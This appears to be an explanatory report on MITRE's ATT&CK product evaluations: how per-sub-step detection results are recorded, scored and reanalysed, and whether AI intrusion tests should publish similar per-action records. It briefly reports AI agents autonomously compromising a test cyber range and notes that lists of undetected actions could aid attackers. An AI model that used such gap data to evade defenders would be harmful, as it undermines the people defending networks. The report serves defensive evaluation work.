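# Publishing step-by-step detection results for AI intrusion tests, on the model of MITRE's product evaluations

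## What MITRE's evaluations and AI intrusion tests are

The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations are public tests of computer security products. MITRE, a not-for-profit corporation that runs research centres for the US government, re-enacts a known hacking group's methods on a test network where a vendor's product is installed, then publishes what the product recorded at each small step of the attack. AI intrusion tests are newer and measure how far an AI system can get in an attack without human help. Researchers build a simulated company network and give the system a goal inside it. For example, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, working on their own, compromised Zero Energy, a hardened test network used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that has no ready-made route for an attacker to find.

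MITRE runs the same sequence of attack steps against every product in a round, so differences in the results come from the products. AI intrusion tests examine the attacker instead, by running different models on the same network. If one model does better than another, the difference comes from the model or from luck, so researchers usually let each model try several times. MITRE's results therefore describe what the defences recorded of the attack, while AI intrusion studies usually report how far the attacker got and seldom what any defences on the network recorded.

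Should an AI intrusion study also publish what the defences detected for each action the AI system took, and if so, what should it withhold? A list of actions that set off no alarm is as useful to attackers as it is to defenders who want to close the gaps.

### The language of attack and detection

The evaluations are named after ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of things that attackers do. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, work on ATT&CK began in 2013 for a research project on whether records from individual computers could reveal an intruder who had already got in. The project needed a common list of attacker behaviour to test its sensors against.

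ATT&CK sorts behaviour mainly by tactic, which is the reason for an action, and by technique, which is the way of carrying it out. In MITRE's example, an intruder wants login credentials (the tactic) and extracts those that a computer has stored (the technique). Below techniques are sub-techniques, which describe the same behaviour more narrowly, and procedures, which are the exact ways particular attackers have done it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version added techniques that involve AI and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

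Most of the products in MITRE's tests are endpoint detection and response (EDR) systems. An endpoint is a computer or server on a network. EDR software runs on each endpoint, records what happens there, and raises an alert when something looks malicious. It can also block the suspicious activity.

Security products provide two kinds of information, telemetry and alerts. Telemetry is like a log showing that a store room opened at 2:14 in the morning, with no judgement about whether a burglar or a cleaner opened it. An alert is like a bell that rings because the event looks like trouble. Telemetry helps a person who is already investigating, whereas an alert gives that person a reason to investigate. AV-Comparatives (2026), an Austrian testing company, makes the same distinction in its product tests, between immediate alerts and visibility that somebody still has to investigate. In a company,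 this work is done in the security operations centre (SOC), the staff and systems that watch alerts and respond to them. MITRE grades products more finely, according to how much information each one gave the analyst about the attacker's purpose and method.

### How MITRE re-enacts an attack

MITRE's method is called emulation, which means copying one particular attacker's behaviour in order. For example, a museum might pay a locksmith to repeat, move for move, a burglary that took place elsewhere.

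Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, an article for MITRE's website, describes how teams divide the work. Intelligence analysts choose an attacker by studying public reporting, malware samples and alerts, and turn its known methods into a scenario. Developers then write the tools and build a victim network in which the scenario can run from start to finish, designing each step to cause system activity that a defender could observe. A third team examines the traces the attack leaves to establish what a product should detect and from which data. MITRE Engenuity's *Methodology Overview*, a page written when a MITRE foundation of that name ran the programme, describes the remaining steps. The product goes into the environment, the evaluation takes place, and MITRE processes the results and receives feedback before publishing. The emulation also includes the same technique in more than one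 form, since a product may catch one form and miss another.

A sub-step is the smallest unit for which MITRE records a result, and each one corresponds to a technique in the catalogue. The attack in the 2020 round, which imitated the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7, had 20 steps. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, count 174 sub-steps within them. The most recent round with published results, from 2025, had two scenarios. MITRE (2025) modelled one on Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks employees and exploits cloud services, and the other on Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group.

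IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, a German trade article, calls MITRE's evaluation an open-book test because MITRE names the attacker months ahead, the techniques are listed in the public catalogue, and vendors tune their products for the scenario. Vendors may also change settings during the test, and MITRE marks the detections that appear only after such a change. A good result therefore shows that a product can detect the behaviour when its vendor has prepared for it, but doesn't guarantee detection on an ordinary customer's network. The results are still informative, because a product that misses a sub-step even after preparation is unlikely to do better without it.

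### The programme since 2018

MITRE launched the evaluations in 2018 because, according to Trifiletti, existing product tests used such different methods that buyers had trouble comparing the results. Vendors submit their products voluntarily, and MITRE publishes every participant's results without ranking them. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations*, an older invitation to vendors, also rules out scores and ratings. The Enterprise evaluation, which covers company networks, drew 12 vendors in its first round and 30 in its fourth, according to Shen and colleagues. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, gives 30 participants for 2023, 19 for 2024 and 11 for 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks were among those that publicly withdrew from the 2025 round. In February 2026 MITRE formed an ATT&CK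 Advisory Council with members from government, industry and academia. Poireault treats the council as support for the whole ATT&CK programme, including the evaluations, but in its announcement MITRE (2026) mentions only the catalogue and its stewardship, and gives the council no governing authority.

Explanations for the fall differ. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told Poireault's magazine in 2025 that his team makes the test harder each year and that "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, a post by the market research firm Forrester, attributes the absences to vendors putting their own product work first. Trifiletti writes of natural variation from year to year, which does not easily explain a drop of nearly two thirds in two years. The test's difficulty and the effort of taking part are both plausible causes, and they would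 reinforce each other, since a harder test takes more preparation.

Vendors are still joining independent tests. In September 2026 the British company SE Labs announced PIVOT, a programme in which its testers imitate state and criminal groups and follow complete attacks through a product's defences. Palo Alto Networks, which had left the 2025 MITRE test, joined PIVOT, as did CrowdStrike and Sophos, which had taken part in the MITRE test. SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027. Testers also differ in what they publish. AV-Comparatives publicly lists only the products that earn its certificate and sends the others private feedback, while MITRE publishes the gaps of every vendor that enters its test.

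A 2026 round of the MITRE evaluations is in preparation or under way. Field Effect (2026), a Canadian security company, announced in May that it was taking part. MITRE does not appear to have published results by the beginning of December 2026. That would not be late, since MITRE published its 2025 results on 10 December 2025.

### Ranges, agents and runs

A cyber range, such as Zero Energy, is a simulated network built for practising attack and defence.

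Here, an agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that has access to tools, is given a goal, and chooses each step based on the result of the last one. For example, an agent asked to book a table for dinner might find the first two restaurants full and book a third. In an intrusion test, the agent's tools let it enter commands on a computer, read the output and try something else.

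A run is one complete attempt at the task. An action is a single step in a run, such as a command or a tool call. The transcript is the full log of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results.

The transcript of an AI intrusion test records only what passed between the agent and its tools. If an action triggers an alert in the security operations centre, the agent is not usually notified, so the alert is missing from the transcript. To see how the defences responded, researchers have to collect the defences' own logs and match them to the agent's actions. The result is a per-action detection record, a table that pairs each action in a run with what the defences logged, alerted on or blocked. It is the nearest equivalent to MITRE's published sub-steps, but an agent chooses its own actions, so two runs rarely produce the same list.

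### Why the outcome alone cannot show whether defenders would have caught an attack

Two tests by human attackers had the same outcome but different detection results. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has red teams, groups that attack an organisation with its permission to test it. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) covers two such exercises. At both organisations the testers reached domain-level compromise, broadly, control of the system that manages accounts and permissions across the network. One organisation's SOC had detected and contained the initial intrusion, while the other organisation's defenders detected nothing. A study that published only the furthest point reached would have given both organisations the same entry. The first organisation's result also shows that containing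 one intrusion does not guarantee stopping the attackers for good.

The same ambiguity affects a run by an AI agent. Suppose an agent reaches its goal after sixty actions, and the published outcome is "goal reached". The fourth action may have raised an alert, in which case an attentive SOC could have stopped the agent there. All sixty may have left only telemetry, so nobody would have had a reason to look. Or the range may have had no detection software, so the run is no evidence about detection.

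Failed runs are also hard to interpret. An agent may stop short because a security product blocked it, because it misread an error message, or because it ran out of time. Only the first shows that the defences worked, so a reader who sees that an agent failed on a defended range may wrongly credit the defences.

Shen and colleagues explain that each scenario in MITRE's evaluations has a detection test, in which the attack runs to its end without intervention, and, in the later rounds, a protection test, in which the defences may block it. In the detection test, the attack succeeds against every product by design, so buyers can compare products only by the record of the individual sub-steps. AV-Comparatives likewise switches the products it tests to a detection-only mode and assesses each step of a 14-stage attack separately.

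PIVOT uses complete attacks and records the outcome, but SE Labs also wants buyers to be able to distinguish between products that identified malicious activity, products that interrupted the attack before serious harm was possible, and products that detected something but still let the attacker move further through the network. SE Labs' chief executive, Simon Edwards, named attacks by autonomous AI agents among the reasons for the programme, according to Poireault. His customers would need the same distinctions from a study of such an agent, and reporting only how far the agent got would not provide them.

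A step-by-step record has a weakness too, because an alert that stands out on a quiet test network may be one of a great many on a working network, most of them false. IT-Administrator warns that high detection rates reveal little about false alarms or the effort of running a product, and AV-Comparatives adds harmless administrative activity to its tests to see how much noise each product makes. An alert at the fourth action is therefore evidence that the defenders had a chance to catch the agent at that point, but whether they would have done so depends on how many other alerts were waiting, who was on duty, and how quickly the agent got through the actions that followed.

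## What a published MITRE result contains

Each entry in MITRE's published results covers one product and one sub-step. In sub-step 13.C.1 of the 2018 round, which imitated the hacking group APT3, the testers read a single entry in the Windows registry, the database where Windows and its programs keep their settings. The step was nearly harmless. Ordinary programs read the registry all the time, but an intruder does it to learn about the computer. The security blog reply-to-all (2019) listed the results for this sub-step by product, with notes on what each product showed.

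### From the test network to the web page

The testers performed the registry read at its place in the sequence, using a ready-made attack tool. They then had to find out what the product had recorded in its console, the screen a customer's analysts would use. According to MITRE, as quoted in a blog post by the Chinese security company NSFOCUS that reproduces MITRE's definitions, vendors present their detections in their own terms, and MITRE's staff translate them into common categories.

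MITRE required proof before it accepted a detection. In 2018 the proof could be the view in the console, the search that brought up the data, or output such as a process tree, a diagram of which program started which. The proof had to concern the action under test, so MITRE recorded no detection if an alert went off at the same moment for another reason. A product's analysis of what a suspicious file could do did not count either, because the proof had to show that the action had taken place.

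According to the notes, three products detected the same harmless registry read but would have shown their customers quite different things. The first displayed the event in a process tree with the command that caused it, and tagged it with the correct ATT&CK technique, Query Registry. MITRE recorded telemetry for the event and "enrichment", a category of that round, for the tag. The second displayed the event and linked it to an earlier alert about a script file, so MITRE recorded telemetry with the modifier "tainted", meaning that the product treated the event as suspicious because of an earlier detection. The third made a similar link, and its vendor's monitoring service also raised an alert, which MITRE recorded as "general behavior".

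MITRE then publishes the entry on its website. According to a guide to the 2022 results (MITRE Engenuity, 2022), the reader picks a vendor, then an emulated attacker, then a scenario to reach a table with a row for each sub-step. From each row, the reader can open the screenshots, detection criteria and data sources. A separate page describes how the vendor had configured its product.

The table below shows the registry read in the 2022 format. The 2018 rules required only that the proof relate to the action, but by 2020 MITRE's definitions referred to criteria assigned to the behaviour under test.

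| Field | What it holds | The registry read, 13.C.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step and sub-step | The action's place in the scenario | Step 13, part C, action 1 |
| Technique | The matching entry in ATT&CK | Query Registry |
| Detection criteria | What the proof has to show | That the registry read took place |
| Category | How much the product told the analyst | Telemetry and enrichment, for one product |
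| Modifier | A qualification of the category | Tainted, for another product |
| Data source | The kind of record behind the detection | Records of running programs and their commands |
| Screenshot | The proof as it appears in the console | A process tree containing the event |

### The categories and modifiers of the 2022 round

In the 2022 round, MITRE imitated the criminal group Wizard Spider and the Russian state group Sandworm. It kept the categories from the 2020 round, which NSFOCUS took as a sign that the scheme had stabilized. The categories rank results by how much information a product gave the analyst, and the registry read illustrates the differences between them.

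| Category | Meaning | What an analyst would learn about the registry read |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | The vendor had no sensor on that computer | Nothing, because the product was not there |
| None | The product was there but had no data that met the criteria | Nothing |
| Telemetry | A record that the event happened, with no judgement | A program read this registry entry at this time |
| General | The event looks malicious or abnormal | Something suspicious happened |
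| Tactic | The product also indicates the purpose | Somebody is gathering information about this computer |
| Technique | The product also indicates the method | Somebody is gathering information by querying the registry |

Vendors had to declare before the test which computers they would not cover, which kept them from changing a "none" to "not applicable" afterwards. A "none" came without notes or screenshots, so a reader can see that the product missed the sub-step but not why.

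A higher category means more information, which is not always better. If a product raised a technique-level alert each time a program read the registry, analysts would soon ignore the alerts. Telemetry may be the most sensible response to such a common action, particularly if the product links it to more suspicious activity nearby.

The categories also don't record whether the product notified the analyst, which matters to a security operations centre. In 2019 MITRE had a modifier called "alert" for detections that reached the analyst as a notification, such as an icon or an item in a queue, but it dropped the modifier in 2020. Shen and colleagues treat everything above telemetry as an alarm, which is a reasonable reading, but MITRE's definition of "technique" requires only a description at that level of detail. A reader has to open the screenshot to find out whether the description came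 as a notification.

Two modifiers remained. One, "Delayed", means the detection reached the analyst late, for example because a machine-learning system needed more time to process the data. MITRE did not apply it to the short wait that is normal for any product, or to delays caused by connection problems on the test network.

"Configuration change" marks the detections that depended on a vendor's changes to the settings during the test. MITRE distinguished three kinds of change:

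- The vendor made the sensor collect new data.
- The vendor changed the detection logic, for example by writing a new rule or switching on an existing one.
- The vendor changed the display, so that data the product already held became visible.

A change to the display reveals something the product already had, so readers should weigh it differently from a rule written after the attack, which is mostly evidence of the vendor's engineers' ability to write rules.

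The protection tests use a simpler scale of "not applicable", "none" and "blocked". MITRE credits a block only if the product notified the user. If the attack step failed and the console showed no sign of a block, the entry is "none", so that products don't get credit for an attacker's own failure. Once a product has stopped an attack, the later steps never happen, so their rows contain no information about the product.

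### The coverage formulas

MITRE summarises a product's entries with counts of sub-steps. Dividing each count by the number of sub-steps that applied to the product gives a percentage:

- Visibility = sub-steps with telemetry or any higher category ÷ applicable sub-steps
- Analytic coverage = sub-steps with a general, tactic or technique detection ÷ applicable sub-steps
- Telemetry coverage = sub-steps with a telemetry detection ÷ applicable sub-steps

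Shen and colleagues give figures for one product in the 2020 round. The product had some record of 152 of the round's 174 sub-steps, so its visibility was 152 ÷ 174, or 87%. It raised an alarm for 64 of those 152 and none for the other 88, so its analytic coverage was 64 ÷ 174, or 37%. An analyst investigating the attack would have found traces of most sub-steps, but the product would have prompted an investigation at little more than a third of them.

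Telemetry coverage is the hardest of the three figures to interpret. In 2020 MITRE could record several detections for one sub-step, so a sub-step with both telemetry and a technique detection counted towards both telemetry coverage and analytic coverage. *Carbanak+FIN7*, an account of that round by the vendor WithSecure, explains that such a sub-step counted only once towards visibility. In 2022 MITRE kept only the most informative detection for each sub-step. Visibility then became the sum of the other two figures, and a product's telemetry coverage fell when it improved from telemetry to technique on a sub-step. Very good and very poor products can therefore both have low telemetry coverage.

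A detection rate depends on which steps or sub-steps are counted. *Hunting down Sandworm and Wizard Spider*, by the Slovak security company ESET, reports that ESET's product detected 75 of the 90 sub-steps that applied to it in the 2022 round, or 83%. The round had 109 sub-steps in all, and 75 is 69% of that total. ESET also reported detecting all 15 applicable steps, or 100%, because a step counts as detected if the product detects anything within it. All three percentages are correct, so a vendor can advertise the highest one.

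Researchers use different formulas too. Shen and colleagues define analytic coverage as the number of alarms divided by the number of visible sub-steps, to measure how often a product recognises the attack when it has the data. This gives the product from the 2020 example a score of 64 ÷ 152, or 42%, instead of 37%. Anyone comparing a figure from their paper with one from a vendor's website should check which formula each uses.

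### The downloadable data file

MITRE Engenuity's guide tells advanced users that they can download the results as a JSON file, a structured text format that programs can read. The file is useful mainly because the website shows one vendor at a time, so comparing vendors there would take a reader hours of clicking and copying.

Security Risk Advisors, a security consultancy, turned the files from the 2018 round into a small database. Each record gives the vendor, the technique, a yes or no for each kind of detection, and any modifiers. The consultancy published queries with it. One ranks techniques by how many products missed them, and another does the same but excludes telemetry, counting only alerts for general or specific behaviour as detections. A third compares all vendors on a single technique. Defenders can use the results to see where changing vendors would not help.

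With the same data, readers can recalculate any vendor's coverage without the detections that came late or needed a configuration change. They can also find the first sub-step at which a product did more than record telemetry, and the longest stretch of the attack during which it raised no alarm. The summary percentages show neither. Two products can both have 60% analytic coverage even if one raised its first alarm at the third sub-step and the other at the fortieth.

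The file lists the sub-steps in order but does not record how they depended on one another. An attack branches, and a program that the intruder downloads early may cause everything that later happens on one computer. Shen and colleagues had to rebuild these connections from the attack procedures that MITRE publishes separately. The formulas count every sub-step equally, even though missing the one in which the downloaded program starts can cut off an investigation, while missing a side action may do no harm.

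The 2025 data may be harder to get. Chelmo (2026) complained in *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK Evals* that the raw JSON file was inaccessible in January 2026, about a month after MITRE published the results. He does not say whether the fault was temporary or MITRE had withheld the file. Chelmo is a marketing director at the security company Exabeam, which did not take part in the round but works with data from the vendors that did. In its December 2025 announcement, MITRE promised publicly available results but did not mention a data file. If the file is missing, outsiders can still read each vendor's results but cannot readily repeat the calculations above.

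### How the format changed between rounds

MITRE has revised its way of recording detections several times.

| Round | How MITRE recorded detections |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Six categories: none, telemetry, indicator of compromise (a match with a known malicious file, address or name), enrichment, general behavior and specific behavior. Three modifiers: delayed, tainted, configuration change |
| 2019 | Six categories: none, telemetry, general, tactic, technique, and a category for detections by a hired monitoring service. Seven modifiers, including "alert" |
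| 2020 | "Not applicable" replaces the monitoring-service category. Only "delayed" and "configuration change" remain as modifiers. Protection tests begin |
| 2022 | The same categories and modifiers, but only the most informative detection for each sub-step |
| 2024 | The number and severity of alerts in each scenario join the results |
| 2025 | More weight on reliable alerts that give the analyst context, and on protection |

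These changes can alter a result from one round to the next even when the product does the same thing. In 2018, the product that tagged the registry read with the correct technique received "enrichment". Under the 2019 definitions, data that specified the ATT&CK technique could qualify as "technique", the highest category. In 2020 MITRE added that a label with the technique's number was not enough for that category, and that the product had to connect a description of the technique to the behaviour under test. A tag alone would then probably have earned only "telemetry".

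Shen and colleagues point out that MITRE never published a mapping between the old categories and the new ones. They regard only "none" and "telemetry" as unchanged, which would make visibility the safest figure to compare over time. But the boundary between those two categories also moved. In 2019, if an analyst had to connect to a computer through the product and fetch its logs by hand, MITRE recorded "none" with a modifier. The 2020 definitions list fetching logs this way as an example of telemetry. Part of any rise in visibility between those two rounds could therefore come from the change in definition.

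The attacks changed too. Shen and colleagues counted 136 sub-steps in 2018, 134 in 2019, 174 in 2020 and 109 in 2022, and a summary by the vendor N-able, *MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK evaluation*, gives 80 for 2024. Each round also copied different attackers, whose methods may be easier or harder to detect, so a product that went from 80% to 90% may have improved or may have faced an easier attack.

The newer rounds also report alert volume, which the older ones did not. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* welcomes these figures because some vendors had issued thousands of alerts in a single scenario. The older formulas did not lower scores for this, so a product that scored high in an early round may have produced too many alerts to be usable.

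In 2025 the attack included activity in the cloud and, for the first time, reconnaissance, the stage in which an attacker gathers information before breaking in. According to Forrester, the vendors no longer entered comparable products. In earlier years most had tested their EDR software, but in 2025 several combined it with tools for email, networks or cloud services, and one entered a whole managed service. One of the seven protection tests consisted only of harmless activity, so any block was a false alarm. MITRE dropped another, on the manipulation of trust between login systems, because the testers struggled to tell malicious changes from ordinary administration. Its rows are empty for every vendor, and a reader might mistake this for a failure by all of them.

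For these reasons, the data is much better for comparing products within one round than for comparing one product's results over several years. MITRE seems aware of the complaint, since Trifiletti lists consistency among the guiding principles for the 2026 round. She also lists continuous evolution, and it will be hard to achieve a high degree of both.

### A leaner record

The summary in AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation Certification Test 2026* is a table with a column for each of the attack's 14 steps. A filled circle in the upper row means the product raised an alert at that step, and one in the lower row means it recorded telemetry. The published report on one certified product shows alerts for 11 steps and telemetry for all 14.

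A reader can take in this matrix in seconds, faster than MITRE's table, and it shows directly whether the product raised an alert. MITRE's 2022 categories don't show that, so readers have to check the screenshots. AV-Comparatives doesn't tell vendors the attack sequence beforehand. Alongside the matrix, it reports the results of its five noise tests and the product's alert volume, here 245 alerts grouped into three incidents.

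A step in the AV-Comparatives test can contain several techniques, while a MITRE sub-step corresponds to one, so the AV-Comparatives results are less detailed. In the discovery step, the testers explored the computer and the network around it using six techniques, including listing the running programs and checking which groups an account belonged to. All six share one verdict for alerts and one for telemetry, so a filled circle could mean that the product recorded all six or only some of them. AV-Comparatives acknowledges in its comment on this step that the screenshots do not show every command.

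A yes-or-no result also omits an alert's severity. According to the same comment, the testers saw no active alerts during discovery but found low-severity alerts when they searched the records. The empty circle is defensible, because nobody would have responded urgently to those alerts, but a reader who saw only the matrix would assume that the product had raised no alerts at all.

Besides the matrix, AV-Comparatives publishes a full report of about 80 pages, with a list of techniques, a written comment and screenshots for the steps. The testers blurred parts of the screenshots that could reveal too much about their set-up or methods. The report supplies much of what the matrix leaves out, but not a separate verdict for each technique.

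A reader who has only the matrix lacks the screenshots, the technique and the data source. Without screenshots, the reader has to trust the tester's judgement that an alert concerned the attack and that the telemetry was good enough. MITRE Engenuity's guide also recommends using the screenshots to judge whether a team could work with the product. Without the technique and data source, a defender cannot tell what to repair. The defender needs a new sensor or a different setting if the product never collected the relevant data, and a new rule if it collected the data but no rule responded. An empty circle in the alert row next to a filled one in the telemetry row suggests that a rule is missing, but when a step contains six techniques, the defender cannot tell from the circles which of them the rule should cover.

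AV-Comparatives publishes matrices only for products it certifies, and certification requires sufficient visibility into at least two-thirds of the steps. In a 14-step test, that means at least ten steps, so every published matrix has at most four without sufficient visibility.

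## What outside analysts have learned from the published results

Publishing every sub-step takes work that is worthwhile only if people outside the programme can learn from the results. University researchers, a US national laboratory, market analysts and trade journalists have used MITRE's data, and several found things MITRE had not set out to measure.

### The attack as a graph

The fullest analysis is by Shen and colleagues at universities in the US and China. They collected about 16,400 detection results from the first four Enterprise rounds (2018 to 2022), covering 37 vendors and 82 techniques.

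MITRE's list of sub-steps does not show which action led to which, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks of the 2022 round as graphs. They read the procedure behind each sub-step and left out sub-steps that only describe a feature of another action, such as the encryption of a connection. Each remaining sub-step became a point. They joined two points if the earlier sub-step started the program that carried out the later one, or wrote a file that the later one read.

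Shen and colleagues used the graphs to test whether a defender could have followed the attack from beginning to end. The 2022 attack involved six computers, so a complete record should form six separate pieces, one for each computer. For each product, they kept only the sub-steps it had recorded and counted the remaining pieces. If a product had missed a sub-step that connected two parts of the attack, one piece split into two. They expected five pieces from the eight products that did not support Linux, because one of the six computers ran it. Of the 30 products, 25 had the expected number of pieces, and the other five had between six and 13.

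This reflects well on the vendors, but it does not show that the products connected the events for the analyst. The researchers drew the connections themselves, and a product could have recorded every link but still displayed the events as unrelated entries. MITRE's screenshots suggest that this happened. Shen and colleagues found that some products showed the analyst a graph of the attack alongside the detection, while others did not.

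They then examined the 22 vendors' protection tests to see how early each product blocked an attack. For two of the attacks, they chose the point at which malicious intent was evident. In one, the victim opened a Word document that downloaded and ran malware. Of the 22 products, 21 blocked it, 19 of them by the chosen point. In the other, the attacker logged in with stolen credentials before downloading and running malware. Again 21 products blocked the attack, but only about half did so when the malware was downloaded and run, and the rest did so only once it was collecting information about the system. The protection rate is 95% for both attacks, and only the step-by-step results show that many products blocked the second attack later. One probable reason is that its early sub-steps were harder to see, since only 64% of products recorded the third sub-step.

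Earlier blocking is not always better because, as the researchers point out, a product that acts before the intent is clear may also block harmless work. MITRE did not yet test for false alarms in 2022, so nobody can tell from the data which of the fast products were better at recognizing attacks and which just blocked activity more readily.

Shen and colleagues also concluded that products need to see connected events before they can respond with confidence. Their evidence is four protection tests that MITRE made by splitting up an attack on a single computer, so that each test contained only a few steps. In three of the tests, 73%, 55% and 68% of products blocked the attack, well below the 95% in the two attacks above. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Those three tests also imitated the work of system administrators or used other stealthy methods, which would have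 made them hard to block in any context, and 91% of products blocked the fourth. To tell whether missing context or stealth lowered the blocking rates, MITRE would have had to run the same actions in protection tests both in isolation and as part of the whole attack.

### What products record and what they recognise

Shen and colleagues also examined how well the vendors as a group handled each technique. They sorted 63 techniques by how many products recorded each one and how often those products raised an alarm for it.

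For 42 of the techniques, the recording and alarm rates were both high or both low. Another 15 were easy to record but hard to recognise as malicious. For example, 95% of products recorded email collection, but they raised an alarm in only 37.5% of those cases, because ordinary users also open and copy email. The remaining six were hard to record but easy to recognise once recorded. Builders of detection systems need better rules for the 15 and better sensors for the six.

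The researchers also wanted a measure of how much detail products gave, because MITRE's analytic coverage treats a vague alarm and a precise one alike. They proposed a "confidence" score:

Confidence = (4 × technique + 3 × tactic + 2 × general + 1 × telemetry) ÷ (4 × visible sub-steps)

Each word in the formula stands for the number of sub-steps detected at that level. A product that recorded ten sub-steps, five with a technique detection and five with telemetry, would score (20 + 5) ÷ 40, or 62.5%. The median score for techniques rose from 50% in 2019 to 72% in 2020 and 88% in 2022. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a judgement. A general alarm adds as much to the score over telemetry as a technique detection adds over a tactic detection, although a SOC gains far more from being alerted at all than from a better label. Anyone who prefers other weights can recalculate the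 scores from the public data.

Among the sub-steps that products recorded, the average share that triggered an alarm also rose, from 69.8% in 2020 to 85.5% in 2022. Some of the increase is probably real progress, though the rounds are only roughly comparable.

Shen and colleagues conclude that a technique is too broad a unit for measuring coverage. In the 2020 round, every product recorded Archive Collected Data, in which an attacker packs up stolen files. In 2022 only one product in 30 did, because the testers carried out the technique in a different way that left traces most products did not collect. If the published record gave only the technique's name, the two results would seem to contradict each other.

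### One product, three percentages

After the 2020 round, CrowdStrike announced that it had 100% detection coverage in all 20 steps of the test. Shen and colleagues compared this claim with the published results, in which CrowdStrike's product had some record of 152 of the 174 sub-steps and raised an alarm for 64.

| What to count | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in which the product detected anything | 20 ÷ 20 | 100% |
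| Sub-steps that the product recorded | 152 ÷ 174 | 87% |
| Sub-steps for which it raised an alarm | 64 ÷ 174 | 37% |

All three figures describe the same product in the same test. The first is the easiest to achieve, because a product could in principle have scored 100% by detecting one sub-step in each of the 20 steps, or 11% of the 174 sub-steps.

The 100% is still worth knowing because it means the product picked up some activity in every step of the attack. Anyone with the 174 rows can calculate all three figures. If MITRE had published only the results for the 20 steps, readers could have calculated only the 100%.

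Detailed data also lets readers check analysts' calculations. Elsewhere in their paper, Shen and colleagues say that the same product raised an alarm for 46.2% of the sub-steps it recorded, but 64 ÷ 152 is 42%. The two figures may come from different ways of counting, or one may be a mistake. Readers can use MITRE's results to find out which.

### From detection counts to an attacker's chances

A company deciding where to spend its security budget wants to know how likely it is to stop an attack and which improvement would help most, as well as which sub-steps a product detected. In *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data*, Outkin, Schulz and colleagues (2021) tried to answer the first two questions with the results of the 2018 round. They did the research at Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US government.

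They imagined a nine-stage attack on an electricity company, beginning with a phishing email and ending with the intruder in a position to take over equipment on the power grid. They modelled the attack as a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. The probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the attacker reached it. At each stage the attacker either moves forward or is caught and has to start again.

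To find the probability of being caught, the researchers matched each of the last six stages with a sub-step in MITRE's test and divided the number of vendors that detected it by the 12 that took part. If nine vendors detected a sub-step, the probability was 75%. The first three stages had no counterpart in the test, so the probability of being caught there is zero in this version of the model.

Some detections help only skilled defenders, so Outkin and colleagues used three of MITRE's 2018 categories to represent three levels of defender. The least skilled can act only on an indicator of compromise, a match with something already known to be malicious, which takes almost no interpretation to use. The middle defender can also act on alerts for specific behavior. The most skilled can also act on alerts for general behavior, which signal that something is wrong without explaining what. Telemetry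 and enrichment do not count for any of the three. The table gives the resulting probabilities for one version of the attack.

| Stage | Least skilled | Middle | Most skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware runs | 17% | 75% | 75% |
| Attacker obtains a password | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Malware contacts the attacker | 8% | 17% | 17% |
| Attacker moves to an engineer's computer | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Attacker finds the grid equipment | 0% | 0% | 42% |
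| Attacker is in position | 0% | 42% | 42% |

An attacker's chance of reaching the final stage without being caught is the product of the chances of getting through each earlier stage. Against the middle defender it is 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.83, or about 10%. The most skilled defender has two more opportunities to detect the attacker, which lower the chance to about 6%. Against the least skilled defender it is 0.83 × 0.92, or 76%, which Outkin and colleagues give as about 80%. This defender also cannot detect an attacker who has reached the final stage, so an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get in and stay.

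The second version of the attack used different sub-steps from MITRE's test. The most skilled defender had a 67% chance of catching the attacker at the final stage, compared with 42% in the first version. But the attacker got that far without interruption about 20% of the time, up from 6%, because detection was weaker at some earlier stages. The researchers conclude that a company should spread its effort over several stages instead of relying on one strong defence.

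The model's main weakness is that it converts the share of vendors that detect a sub-step into a probability. If six of 12 vendors detect a sub-step, the model gives every company an independent 50% chance of detecting it on each attempt. But a company normally has only one of the 12 products. If that product is one of the six, it will probably detect the sub-step every time, and otherwise it will probably miss it every time. The model therefore treats uncertainty about which product a company has as random variation between attempts.

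Multiplying the rates for each stage together has a similar problem. It assumes that detection at one stage is independent of detection at another, but a vendor that does well at one stage is probably more likely to do well at the next. MITRE's data identifies the vendor for every sub-step, so a researcher could check this by counting how many of the 12 vendors missed all the relevant sub-steps.

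The model also assumes that a detection ends the attack immediately. Outkin and colleagues say that the time information takes to get from the logs to an analyst varies widely between defenders and that they had no data on it. The model leaves out false alarms too, so its most skilled defender investigates every vague alert without tiring. The 80%, 10% and 6% are therefore better evidence of the value of skilled analysts and repeated chances to detect than of any real company's risk.

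Even so, MITRE's data improved the model. The researchers had based the probabilities in an earlier version on published research and expert opinion. The open results let them replace some of those opinions with counts, and publish the counts so that others could dispute them.

### Counting the alerts

Forrester has concentrated on alert volume. In the 2024 round, one vendor's product issued over a million alerts in three scenarios. One vendor had more than 5,000 alerts of high or critical severity, while others had fewer than ten. Most products raised a separate alert each time they identified a step as potentially malicious, and did not combine related alerts into one incident. A few gave full visibility with fewer than ten alerts per attack.

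A company may pay to store alerts in a central system that gathers security data from all its products. Forrester estimated this cost for a LockBit ransomware attack on 10,000 computers, assuming a price of $0.30 per gigabyte and an average alert size of one kilobyte. Storing the alerts from one attack would cost between $0.006 and $471.192, depending on the vendor. One alert from each of the 10,000 computers takes up 0.01 gigabytes and costs $0.003 to store, so the products with the lowest storage cost must have issued two alerts in the test and those with the highest 157,064.

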